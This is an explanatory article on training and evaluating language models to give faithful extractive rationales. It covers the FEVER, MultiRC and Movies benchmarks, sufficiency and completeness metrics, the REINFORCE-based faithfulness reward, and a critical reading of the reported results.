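# Training language models to give rationales that are faithful, consistent and indicative of confidence

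## What is a rationale, and what makes one good?

A rationale is the explanation that a language model outputs with its answer. For example, a fact-checking model reads a claim and an encyclopedia article, predicts whether the article supports or refutes the claim, and selects the sentences meant to explain that prediction. Researchers usually build such models by supervised rationale training, in which people mark the passages that justify the correct answer and the model learns to mark the same passages. This teaches the model what a human justification looks like, but does not ensure that its rationale reflects what actually produced its answer. Researchers have therefore added extra terms, called auxiliary objectives, to the training loss. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) adds three, which train the model to give rationales that contain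 the information it uses, stay the same when the input barely changes, and reflect its confidence.

A typical item comes from FEVER, a collection of claims with Wikipedia articles as evidence. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) show the claim "Joan Crawford has had four marriages" next to a passage on the actress's later life. The correct label is "supports". One sentence in the passage states that she married four times, and the next mentions three divorces and a last marriage that ended with her husband's death. The rest is about her withdrawal from public life and her bad relations with two of her children.

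An extractive rationale consists of text selected from the input, so here it would be one of the two sentences about marriages. In a free-text rationale, the model uses its own words, and might write that three divorces and one widowhood make four marriages. Free text is easier to read, but the model can also mention things that aren't in the article. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) discusses both forms alongside chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps that a model writes out before it answers.

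People create the training targets for both extractive and free-text rationales without examining the model's internal computation. For an extractive rationale, the target is a list with a 1 for each sentence that a person marked as evidence and a 0 for every other sentence. For a free-text rationale, it is an explanation that a person wrote.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a model labels the Crawford claim "supports" and highlights the sentence that gives the number of marriages. The model could still have chosen the label from the wording of the claim alone, because some phrases in FEVER claims go with one label far more often than with the other. Glockner and colleagues tested their models on 717 items from a "symmetric" version of FEVER, which other researchers had constructed so that such phrases no longer predict the label. One of their models, trained on human rationales,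 scored 91.9 out of 100 for picking the right sentence and 90.7 for the label on the ordinary test set. On the symmetric set, its label score dropped to 67.8. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar new sentences, but the figures still suggest that a model can display the right sentence without relying on it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the two standard terms. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's answer. They give the example of a text generator trained on human explanations, which is the free-text form of supervised rationale training, as a method that can produce plausible explanations without guaranteeing faithfulness. They also consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive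 explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, its persuasiveness makes matters worse because the judge takes it for the model's actual grounds.

Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since a person who could tell how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions does not measure it either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these highlights than without them, even though none of the highlights would show how the model reached its answer. Sun therefore treats utility, meaning help with the user's own task, as another dimension alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

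The distinction also applies to current models that write at length. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that reasoning text can present a valid path to an answer and still omit factors that affected it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) compares this to psychology experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. It argues that a fluent rationale justifies crediting a model with generating rationales, but not with identifying the source of a decision.

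### Measuring what the model used, and how sure it was

If people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, they can instead change the input and observe the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, defines two such tests. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label on the full input *x*, and let *r* be the rationale.

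Sufficiency measures whether the model gives the same answer when it sees only the rationale. The *ERASER* score is *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*), and a score near zero is good. If the model gives "supports" a probability of 0.95 on the whole Crawford passage and 0.93 on the selected sentence alone, the score is 0.02. Completeness, which many papers call comprehensiveness, measures whether the answer changes when the rationale is removed. The score is *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*), and a high score is good. If deleting the sentence cuts the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, the score is 0.55.

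The Crawford passage also shows a weakness of the completeness test, because a reader can count four marriages from a second sentence too. Deleting the first sentence might therefore lower the probability only to 0.90, a score of 0.05, even though nothing was wrong with the rationale. Glockner and colleagues focused on sufficiency for this reason.

Atanasova and colleagues count how many items keep their label instead of subtracting probabilities. If 90 out of 100 items keep their label when the model sees only the rationale, sufficiency is 90%. If 30 out of 100 keep it when the rationale is removed, completeness is 30%. High sufficiency and low completeness are good here, the reverse of the *ERASER* scores.

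DeYoung and colleagues found with such tests that the more plausible rationale can be the less faithful one on real data. On movie reviews, they compared two ways of scoring words by importance. Attention uses the weights that a network places on its input, while LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention matched the human marks better (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but removing the top words by LIME lowered the model's probability more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention.

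The remaining two notions concern confidence. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it picks, which is 0.95 in the Crawford case. A rationale has confidence indication if one can predict that probability from the rationale. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 on one item and 0.60 on another, and a small predictor that sees only the scores of each rationale's sentences outputs 0.90 and 0.70. The errors are 0.05 and 0.10, so the mean error is 0.075, and the rationales indicate confidence rather well.

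Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of correct answers. A model that gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.90 is calibrated if 90 of them are right. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If a model is badly calibrated, a rationale that perfectly indicates its confidence will still mislead the reader about how often the model is right.

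### The diagnostic study of 2020

The training method of 2021 grew out of an evaluation. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, wanted a way to choose among the many techniques that score the words of an input after a model has finished training. Removal tests were already common, but earlier work had found that models often stay confident after losing most of their input, even when the few remaining words look like nonsense to a person. So the study combined a removal test with four other measures:

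- Human agreement: how well the highest-scoring words match those that people marked.
- Faithfulness: how quickly the model's performance falls as masks replace its highest-scoring words, a tenth of the text at a time.
- Confidence indication: how closely a regression on the word scores recovers the model's confidence.
- Rationale consistency: whether two models that process an input in similar ways, judging by their internal activations, also receive similar explanations for it.
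- Dataset consistency: whether two inputs that one model processes in similar ways receive similar explanations.

The tests covered three tasks: the sentiment of tweets, the sentiment of movie reviews, and e-SNLI, where a model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each task, the researchers trained a convolutional network, a recurrent network (an LSTM) and a pretrained Transformer (BERT), then applied six techniques. Three use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The other three, including LIME, alter the input and record the effect. The gradient techniques performed best overall, but the techniques that alter the input, which are slower, were better at indicating confidence.

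The important finding for the later work on training is that a model can have high faithfulness without high human agreement, or the reverse. On e-SNLI, with the best gradient technique, the convolutional network had a better faithfulness score than BERT (31.6 against 37.1, where lower is better) but matched human marks less well (0.580 against 0.624). Occlusion, which blanks out one word at a time and records the change in output, shows the difference more clearly. Applied to BERT, it matched human marks far better than random scores did (0.537 against 0.297), but its faithfulness score was barely better than theirs (55.2 against 56.1). Overlap with human marks alone would therefore have made the explanations look fairly good. The poor faithfulness score is odd for a technique that works by deleting words, and probably means that the effects of single deletions do not add up to the effect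 of deleting many words together.

This work evaluated explanations but did not improve them. Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), places the study directly before the 2021 paper, which used only faithfulness, confidence indication and dataset consistency from the list as training signals. Human agreement needed no new objective, since supervised training on human rationales already covers it. Rationale consistency compares two models, so using it would have meant training a second one, which Atanasova and colleagues judged too resource-intensive. They also renamed dataset consistency "data consistency" and compared each input with a slightly masked copy of itself instead of with a different input. The property requires similar inputs to receive similar rationales, so a model can have it and still be consistently wrong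 about the facts.

### Three datasets and three scores

The 2021 experiments used three datasets in the versions that DeYoung and colleagues had prepared for their benchmark.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training items | Average document | Share of text in the human rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Whether an article supports or refutes a claim | 97,957 | 12 sentences, 327 tokens | 20.0% |
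| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question is true | 24,029 | 15 sentences, 303 tokens | 17.4% |
| Movies | Whether a review is positive or negative | 1,600 | 37 sentences, 774 tokens | 9.35% |

FEVER, MultiRC and Movies differ in ways that affect every later result. This version of FEVER is the easiest of the three, because the benchmark's makers dropped all claims labelled "not enough info" and all claims that need more than one article. A single sentence is enough evidence for 96,702 of its 97,957 training items. In MultiRC, a single sentence is never enough. For example, to confirm that we see "the discharge of electrons" when we see lightning, a reader has to combine a sentence stating that the electrons are discharged with the next one, which identifies this as lightning. Movies is small, and its reviews mix praise and criticism. Glockner and colleagues show a negative review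 with four sentences of praise in a row before the verdict. The annotators of Movies also marked phrases rather than sentences, so researchers who work with sentences count every sentence that contains a marked phrase, and the rationales then cover more than 9.35% of the text.

Human annotators don't fully agree on which text to mark as a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, of 0.85 for FEVER (from only 24 documents), 0.73 for MultiRC and 0.71 for Movies.

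Label F1 measures the quality of the model's answers. For the label "supports", precision is the share of the model's "supports" predictions that are right, recall is the share of truly supported claims that the model finds, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The reported figure is the average of the two labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

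Rationale F1 applies the same formula to sentences. If a model selects both lightning sentences and one irrelevant sentence, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.80. When an item has several alternative rationales, as the Crawford claim does, the model's selection is compared with the closest one.

Joint accuracy is the share of items for which the model gives the correct label and finds every sentence of one human rationale. If it labels 80 of 100 items correctly, finds a whole rationale for 70 and does both for 60, its joint accuracy is 60%. This measure is severe when rationales are long. A model by Glockner and colleagues, which could select up to two sentences, labelled 67.7% of MultiRC items correctly but had a joint accuracy of 7.1%.

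Researchers disagree about whether rationale F1 and joint accuracy measure anything beyond plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any score based on human labels biases an evaluation towards what people think the model should do. Atanasova and colleagues reply that in fact-checking and question answering, the marked sentences contain the information needed to answer correctly, so a model must find them to give a well-founded answer. That is a fair reason to use the scores to test whether a model finds the evidence, but they don't test faithfulness. In the symmetric FEVER results, a model found the evidence nine times out of ten and still lost 23 points when the wording of the claim stopped helping.

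## How does one model learn the label and the rationale together?

Atanasova and colleagues use a single network that outputs a label for the whole item and a score for every sentence in the document. They illustrate it with a MultiRC item in which the question is "What is Bernardo's last name?" and the proposed answer is "Smith". In the document, one speaker addresses a visitor as "Señor Flynn", and the visitor replies that he would rather go by Bernardo. His last name is Flynn, so the correct label is False. The network predicts False with a probability of 0.9, and Atanasova and colleagues display its scores for seven of the sentences:

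| Sentence | Content | Score | In the rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Opening sentence | 0.1 | No |
| S15 | The visitor is amused | 0.3 | No |
| S16 | He wants a tour before he decides | 0.2 | No |
| S17 | The other speaker agrees and calls him "Señor Flynn" | 0.7 | Yes |
| S18 | He objects to the title | 0.5 | Yes |
| S19 | He remarks that even Los Mundos is less polite | 0.4 | No |
| S20 | He gives his first name, Bernardo | 0.9 | Yes |

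For MultiRC, every sentence with a score of at least 0.5 goes into the rationale. S17 contains the surname and S20 the first name. S18 only just reaches the threshold, and it helps a reader see that both names belong to the same man. In FEVER and Movies, one item can have several alternative human rationales, so the researchers keep only the highest-scoring sentence.

### From the text to two outputs

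The network builds on BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Its input is a single sequence containing the question, the proposed answer and the whole document, with a marker token before the question and before each sentence. BERT turns every token into a vector, and each layer can add information from all the other tokens to that vector. After the last layer, the vector for the marker before S20 can therefore carry information about S17. This helps because S20 contains no surname and looks unimportant on its own.

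Two small output layers, called heads, then take the marker vectors as input. The label head takes the vector in front of the question and outputs a probability for True and one for False. The rationale head takes the vector in front of each sentence and outputs a score for each class, so S17 has one score for True and another for False. Only the scores for the predicted class count towards the rationale, and a sigmoid function first maps them to values between 0 and 1.

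Finally, the network multiplies the label head's output by the sentence scores to get its final label prediction. Atanasova and colleagues describe this multiplication in one sentence and don't specify how they combine the sentence scores into a single factor for each class.

The multiplication is there to make the label depend on the rationale. Let *x* be the input, *e* the rationale and *y* the label. The rules of probability give

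*p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*e* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *e*, *x*).

Atanasova and colleagues instead use

*p*(*y*, *e* | *x*) = *p*(*e* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *e*),

which drops *x* from the last factor. In words, the network selects a rationale from the input and then predicts the label from the rationale alone. If it selects the three Bernardo sentences with a probability of 0.6, and the probability of False given those sentences is 0.9, then the probability of this rationale and label together is 0.54.

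The base training loss has one term for each output:

*L* = *L*_C + *L*_E.

Both terms are cross-entropies, so the loss for a single decision is −ln of the probability that the network gives to the correct choice. *L*_C compares the predicted label with the true one. For Bernardo it is −ln 0.9, or 0.105. *L*_E compares each sentence score with the human mark, which is 1 or 0. If the annotators marked only S17 and S20, S20 adds a loss of 0.105, but S18 adds −ln 0.5, or 0.693, because the network gave a probability of 0.5 to a sentence that nobody marked. The average over the seven sentences is 0.336, and the total loss is 0.441. Lowering the score of S18 to 0.1 would cut that average to 0.252. Training on *L*_E therefore pushes S18 out of the rationale because the annotators didn't mark it, whether or not the network relies on it for the label.

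### Can the rest of the document still affect the label?

The factorisation assumes that the label depends on the input only through the rationale, but the network does not enforce this. The label head uses a vector that BERT computed from the entire document, so a mention of a Mr Smith in S3 could change the label even though S3 had a low score and was not in the rationale. The vectors for the selected sentences also contain information from the surrounding text. DeYoung and colleagues give this mixing as the likely reason why attention weights are unreliable explanations.

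The order of the steps is also a problem. In the formula, the label follows from the rationale. But the rationale uses only the scores for the predicted class, so the network needs a label before it can produce a rationale.

The sufficiency figures that Atanasova and colleagues report allow a rough test of the assumption that the network uses only its rationale. If the assumption held, sufficiency would be 100%, but with the base loss alone it is 85.1% on FEVER, 81.7% on MultiRC and 94.8% on Movies. Some of the shortfall may arise only because the network trained on whole documents and was tested on inputs with most of their sentences missing. Even so, the results don't fit the assumption.

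On FEVER, completeness is also 85.1%, so removing the selected sentence leaves the label unchanged exactly as often as removing everything else. A second sentence with the same evidence, as in the Crawford passage, could explain part of this. The claim could explain more, because the network still reaches a label F1 of 75.6 without the document, compared with 89.3 with the full input. So multiplying by the sentence scores lets the rationale influence the label, but the question and the unselected text can influence it too.

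### Showing the predictor only the selected text

A pipeline avoids the problem by using two networks: an extractor that selects part of the document, and a separate predictor that receives only that part. DeYoung and colleagues built such a system with one BERT model for each step and no shared parameters. They trained the extractor to recognise the sentences people had marked, and the predictor to label items from those sentences. They call such rationales inherently faithful because we know exactly which text the predictor received. In the Bernardo example, S3 could not affect the predictor if the extractor did not select it.

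The guarantee is narrower than it sounds. It covers the text that reached the predictor, but not how the predictor used it or why the extractor chose it. In the older version of the design, which Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016, the extractor and the predictor train together. As *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) sets out, the extractor samples a 0 or a 1 for every token, the predictor labels the item from the tokens marked 1, and training minimises the expected prediction error plus a penalty on the selection. The paper's version of the penalty is

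λ₁ × max(0, share of tokens selected − *d*) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected) / (number of tokens − 1).

The first part is zero until the rationale exceeds a desired length *d*, measured as a fraction of the text. The second grows with each switch between selected and unselected tokens, so it is smaller for unbroken passages. For example, suppose *d* is 0.2 and the extractor selects 30 of 100 tokens in two separate blocks inside the text. The excess length is 0.1 and there are four switches, so the penalty is 0.1λ₁ + 0.04λ₂.

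This joint training needs no human rationales, but it can go wrong in ways that the guarantee doesn't cover. *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises a 2021 criticism by Jacovi and Goldberg that the extractor, which has access to the whole text, can in effect predict the label itself and then pass on whichever words most strongly indicate that label. Jacovi and Goldberg call the results "Trojan explanations". The predictor uses the selected words, but they no longer show how the system reached its decision. Training can also collapse. When DeYoung and colleagues trained this design on MultiRC without human rationales, its selections had no overlap with the human ones, but its label F1 was 0.648. Their own pipeline avoids both problems, but it needs human marks to train the extractor separately.

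The extractor may also leave out evidence. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a 2019 remedy by Yu and colleagues, who added a third network that predicts the label from the unselected text. The extractor is trained to make that network's predictions less accurate, which pushes it to select all the useful evidence.

Glockner and colleagues need only one network. They pair the question with each sentence in turn, and also with no sentence at all, and let the same BERT model predict a label for every pair. The sentence with the most confident prediction becomes the rationale, and its prediction becomes the answer. During training, each pair *i* has a prediction loss *l*ᵢ and a confidence *c*ᵢ, and the total loss is

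Σ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = exp(*c*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*c*ⱼ/τ).

The weights add up to 1, and τ controls how strongly they concentrate on the most confident pairs. If two sentences have losses of 0.1 and 2.0, equal weights give a total of 1.05, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.29. The network can therefore lower its loss by assigning high confidence to sentences that lead to the right label. Human rationales are optional, but adding them as a second training signal improved the selections. The answer comes from one known sentence, but Glockner and colleagues note that the method can't identify which words in it mattered.

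### What the restriction costs

All of these restricted designs lose context. If the pipeline of DeYoung and colleagues selects S20, the predictor's input includes a man's first name, Bernardo, but not his surname. Glockner and colleagues also built a version that can select two sentences, but it encodes them separately before combining their vectors. It still can't select enough sentences for the 6,684 of 24,029 MultiRC training items that need three or more.

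*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) makes the more general objection that a good rationale may complement the question instead of replacing it. In one of its examples, the answer options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and the human rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. A predictor that sees the rationale without the question has to guess what was asked. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with human rationales, predictors that also received the input were 5–12% more accurate. Because this pipeline hides even the question, the loss of accuracy should be smaller for a fact-checking system that always shows the claim to its predictor.

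The two reference systems in the 2021 experiments are the pipeline of DeYoung and colleagues and the best rationale-supervised models of Glockner and colleagues. The joint model below is trained with only the base loss.

| Dataset | System | Label F1 | Rationale F1 | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | DeYoung and colleagues | 87.7 | 88.0 | 78.1 |
| FEVER | Glockner and colleagues | 90.7 | 91.9 | 83.9 |
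| FEVER | Joint model | 89.3 | 93.9 | 80.1 |
| MultiRC | DeYoung and colleagues | 63.3 | 41.6 | 0.0 |
| MultiRC | Glockner and colleagues | 65.5 | 51.4 | 7.1 |
| MultiRC | Joint model | 71.0 | 78.3 | 16.2 |
| Movies | DeYoung and colleagues | 86.0 | 71.7 | 40.7 |
| Movies | Glockner and colleagues | 85.6 | 72.6 | 43.9 |
| Movies | Joint model | 87.4 | 73.8 | 59.4 |

An ordinary BERT classifier, which reads the whole document and gives no rationale, gets a label F1 of 90.2 on FEVER, 67.3 on MultiRC and 90.1 on Movies. The pipeline scores 2.5 to 4.1 points lower across the three datasets. The joint model scores slightly lower than the ordinary classifier on FEVER and Movies but 3.7 points higher on MultiRC, where the evidence always spans several sentences. Reading those sentences together probably helps, though the joint model also learned from human rationales, unlike the ordinary classifier.

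The rationale F1 scores may not be comparable. Atanasova and colleagues report an average over two classes, selected and unselected sentences, while Glockner and colleagues appear to score only the selected ones. Most sentences are easy to leave out, so including the unselected class can raise a model's score. For example, an F1 of 96 on unselected sentences and 60 on selected ones averages to 78.

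The FEVER results add to this suspicion. The share of correctly labelled items that also have a complete rationale (joint accuracy divided by label accuracy) is 89.6% for the joint model and 92.5% for the model of Glockner and colleagues, even though the joint model has the higher rationale F1. On MultiRC, however, the joint model's joint accuracy is more than twice the other model's, and the averaging doesn't affect that measure. The advantage there looks real, even if the 27-point gap in rationale F1 exaggerates it.

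### Adding the three objectives, and what they cost

Atanasova and colleagues chose a joint network partly because it lets them experiment by switching the human rationales or any added objective on and off without changing anything else. The terms for faithfulness, data consistency and confidence indication are added to *L*_C + *L*_E without weights, so an increase of 0.2 counts the same in every term. This leaves fewer settings to tune, but a term with large values can dominate the training.

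The extra computation comes mainly from additional forward passes (runs of the network on an input). The base model needs one pass per training item.

- Faithfulness adds two passes, one on the selected sentences alone and one on the unselected sentences alone.
- Data consistency adds one pass, on a copy of the input with a few masked words.
- Confidence indication adds none. A small linear layer predicts the confidence from the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores, which the network has already computed.

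Training with all three objectives takes four passes per item instead of one. After training, the network needs only one pass to give a label and a rationale.

The experiments were small by current standards. Atanasova and colleagues trained for up to 10 passes (epochs) through the training data, with a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.00002, and kept the version that did best on validation data. Movie reviews can exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the researchers split them into overlapping windows of 500 tokens and used up to 1,200 tokens per review. Training took about seven hours for FEVER and three for MultiRC on one graphics card, and two hours for Movies on two cards. Atanasova's thesis uses the same architecture and losses.

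Each result is the mean of three runs with different random seeds, which give only a rough idea of the random variation. The Movies test set has just 200 reviews, so one percentage point of accuracy there is two reviews.

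## How can training reward a rationale for containing what the model uses?

The base loss only compares a rationale with human annotations. Atanasova and colleagues add a faithfulness objective that tests the rationale against the model's own prediction. During training, they delete text from the input and check whether the predicted label changes. The reward is high if the rationale's sentences alone are enough to produce that label and the remaining sentences are not. This turns the sufficiency and completeness tests into a training signal. It only works for rationales extracted from the input, so free-text explanations need other rewards.

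### From sentence scores to a reward

For the Bernardo item, the calculation has four steps:

1. The network reads the whole item, predicts False and gives each sentence a score.
2. A random draw decides which sentences to keep, with the scores as probabilities. It keeps S20, which has a score of 0.9, nine times out of ten, and S1, which has a score of 0.1, one time out of ten.
3. The network predicts a label from the kept sentences alone, with mask tokens in place of the others.
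4. The network predicts a label from the other sentences alone.

With the seven scores in the example, a draw keeps 3.1 sentences on average, and about one draw in ten keeps exactly S17, S18 and S20. The reward for a draw is

*R* = *S* − *C* − |*k* − λ|.

*S* is 1 if the kept sentences alone produce the original label, and 0 if they don't. *C* is 1 if the other sentences alone produce it, and 0 if they don't. The last term is a penalty, where *k* is the share of sentences in the selection and λ is a target share, which Atanasova and colleagues set to 0.5. If the draw keeps S17, S18 and S20, *k* is 3/7, or 0.43, and the penalty is 0.07. The reward then depends on the two new predictions:

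| Do the kept sentences alone give False? | Do the other sentences alone give False? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.93 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.07 |
| No | No | −0.07 |
| No | Yes | −1.07 |

The two outcomes with a reward of −0.07 can have different causes. If both parts give False, the document may contain the evidence twice, as in the passage with two sentences about Joan Crawford's marriages. If neither gives False, the draw may have split the evidence, for example by keeping Bernardo's first name and leaving out his surname. Apart from the penalty, duplicated evidence and half of the evidence earn the same reward.

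*S* and *C* use the label the network originally predicted, even if it is wrong. If the network had predicted True, a selection could earn 0.93 for preserving True. This is appropriate because a faithful rationale for a mistake should contain whatever led to it.

However, the reward ignores any change in confidence that leaves the label the same. If removing the kept sentences lowers the probability of False from 0.90 to 0.55, *C* is still 1. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that some mismatch between an explanation and a model's reasoning is unavoidable, so faithfulness should not be judged as all-or-nothing. Averaging over many items makes the measure less crude, but the average still misses these changes in confidence.

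### Why the reward needs REINFORCE

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss. That doesn't work here because the draw turns each score into a 0 or a 1. Raising the score of S18 from 0.50 to 0.51 will almost always leave the selection, and therefore the reward, unchanged. The labels that determine *S* and *C* also change in jumps, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

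Atanasova and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that never needs the gradient of the reward. It makes a selection more probable if the reward was positive and less probable if it was negative. In symbols, with *c* for the selection and *p*(*c*) for its probability,

∇ E[*R*] = E[*R* × ∇ ln *p*(*c*)].

The left side is the direction in which the average reward grows fastest. The right side is an average over draws, so a single draw is enough to estimate it.

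For a sentence with score *p*, the update to the number that goes into the sigmoid is proportional to *R* × (*c* − *p*), where *c* is 1 if the draw kept the sentence and 0 if it didn't. With the reward of 0.93, S17 gets 0.93 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.28, so its score goes up. S19, which the draw left out, gets 0.93 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.37, so its score goes down. With the reward of −0.07, the updates are only −0.02 and 0.03.

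These estimates are noisy because all the sentences in a draw share one reward. Suppose a draw keeps the irrelevant S1 together with the three useful sentences. The reward is still 0.93, since four out of seven is as close to one half as three out of seven, and S1's score rises by 0.84, more than any other sentence's. Nine draws in ten leave S1 out, however, and each lowers its score by 0.09, which together cancel the increase. The scores of irrelevant sentences therefore drift up and down until enough draws have accumulated. Later training methods avoid this noise by using losses that backpropagation can handle directly.

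In this formula, the two extra predictions only supply the values of *S* and *C*, and the update goes to the sentence scores. The objective therefore does not directly train the label head to answer correctly from partial text, although its answers can still change because both heads share the same BERT model.

### A target of half the document

The penalty prevents the network from keeping the whole document, which would always preserve the label. But a λ of 0.5 is far above the share of text that people marked, which is at most 20% in the three datasets. In a MultiRC document of 15 sentences, the target is seven or eight sentences, while the human share would be two or three. Selecting the same share as people did incurs a penalty of about 0.30 on FEVER, 0.33 on MultiRC and 0.41 on Movies. Atanasova and colleagues used validation data to choose among 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so they didn't try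 any value close to the human shares.

The penalty is at most 0.5, so it cannot outweigh a change in *S* or *C*. It matters most when the label stays the same whatever is deleted. Then *S* and *C* are both 1, the reward is just −|*k* − 0.5|, and any random half of the document gets as high a reward as the evidence. The penalty favours selecting half the document, but the loss on the human marks pushes most scores towards zero.

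A large target makes some sense, because deleting half the document is more likely to delete all copies of the evidence. On FEVER and Movies, however, the final rationale is only the highest-scoring sentence, whatever share the network learned to select.

### Sufficiency rose more than completeness improved

Atanasova and colleagues measured sufficiency and completeness on test items, with and without the faithfulness objective. High sufficiency and low completeness are good. The last column is sufficiency minus completeness, which corresponds to *S* − *C* in the reward.

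| Dataset | Training | Sufficiency | Completeness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Base loss | 85.1 | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| FEVER | With faithfulness | 97.4 | 83.6 | 13.8 |
| MultiRC | Base loss | 81.7 | 69.2 | 12.5 |
| MultiRC | With faithfulness | 82.3 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
| Movies | Base loss | 94.8 | 92.2 | 2.6 |
| Movies | With faithfulness | 96.6 | 91.3 | 5.3 |

All six changes go in the intended direction, but only one is large. On FEVER, the selected sentence preserved the label for an additional 12.3% of items, or about 750 of the 6,111 in the test set. On MultiRC, the increase of 0.6 points is about 29 of 4,848 items. On Movies, the changes of 1.8 and 0.9 points are about four and two of the 200 reviews, too few to support any conclusion.

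One FEVER item shows the kind of change that produced the large increase. The claim is that the actress Zoey Deutch did not portray Rosemarie Hathaway in *Vampire Academy*. Both versions of the network correctly predicted "refutes" with a probability of 0.99. The network trained with only the base loss selected a sentence giving Deutch's full name, date of birth and profession, which is irrelevant to the claim. With the faithfulness objective, it selected the sentence that names the role and the film. Atanasova and colleagues report that the objective improves rationales mainly for items the base network already labelled correctly, and has little effect on those it got wrong.

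On FEVER, training for faithfulness only lowered completeness, the share of cases in which removing the rationale leaves the label unchanged, from 85.1% to 83.6%. So the objective taught the network to select a sentence that is enough to predict the label, but the label seldom depended on that sentence.

### How often does the claim alone give the answer?

The first network's confidence in the Deutch case is suspicious because a date of birth can't refute the claim. The network either used another sentence or responded to something in the claim, perhaps the words "did not". Atanasova and colleagues tested the second possibility on FEVER and MultiRC by giving their trained networks only the claim, or only the question and proposed answer. A network that relied on evidence should have done badly without it.

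| Training | FEVER F1 | FEVER accuracy | MultiRC F1 | MultiRC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base loss | 75.6 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 63.5 |
| With data consistency | 68.2 | 75.6 | 54.5 | 61.3 |
| With faithfulness | 73.4 | 73.9 | 57.8 | 61.4 |
| With confidence indication | 73.2 | 73.7 | 49.7 | 60.1 |
| With all three | 73.5 | 73.8 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Base loss, full input | 89.3 | 89.4 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

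The base network labelled three out of four FEVER claims correctly without any evidence. Atanasova and colleagues use a "random" baseline of 37.1% on FEVER and 31.6% on MultiRC, but guessing randomly between two labels would be right half the time. Compared with 50%, the claim still provides a lot of information about the label on FEVER, and the question and answer provide some on MultiRC.

Every objective lowered the network's scores when it was tested without evidence. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that the objectives make the network rely more on the document, and that data consistency and confidence indication are the most promising for reducing the bias. The accuracy results make that claim look weaker. Data consistency lowered F1 on FEVER by 7.4 points but accuracy by only 0.1. If the two labels were equally common, an accuracy of 75.6 would be incompatible with an F1 below 74,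 so either the test set is unbalanced or the reported F1 of 68.2 is a misprint. Confidence indication lowered F1 on MultiRC by 9.7 points and accuracy by 3.4, which suggests that the network mostly shifted towards predicting one label.

With all three objectives, F1 on MultiRC without the document fell from 59.4 to 59.0. F1 on the full input fell by about as much, to 70.5, so the benefit of reading the document was 11.5 points instead of 11.6. Measured by accuracy, the benefit grew from 7.9 to 10.2 points. On FEVER, the faithfulness objective raised the benefit from 13.7 to 16.1 F1 points. The evidence that the model relies more on the document is reasonable but modest on FEVER, and on MultiRC it depends on whether the benefit is measured by F1 or accuracy.

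On FEVER, the base network is right on 89.4% of items with the full input and 75.7% with the claim alone. Because there are only two possible labels, these two sets of predictions must agree on between 65.1% and 86.3% of items. The network's sufficiency of 85.1% is within that range, so the selected sentence may have added nothing to the claim.

For the network trained with faithfulness, the same calculation gives a range of 63.5% to 84.3%. Its sufficiency is 97.4%, 13 points above the top of that range, so on at least 13% of items the selected sentence restored a label that the claim alone did not produce. This is better evidence for the objective than the raw increase in sufficiency.

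The lower limit also helps to explain the poor completeness. At least 63.5% of the labels stay the same when the entire document is removed, so removing one sentence will rarely change them, no matter how well the network chooses it.

A general correction is to compare the rationale with an empty input. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) attributes the idea to a 2020 paper by Carton and colleagues, and *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) gives a formula. Let *A* be 1 minus the drop in probability when the model sees only the rationale, and let *A*₀ be the same quantity for an empty input. Normalised sufficiency is

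(*A* − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

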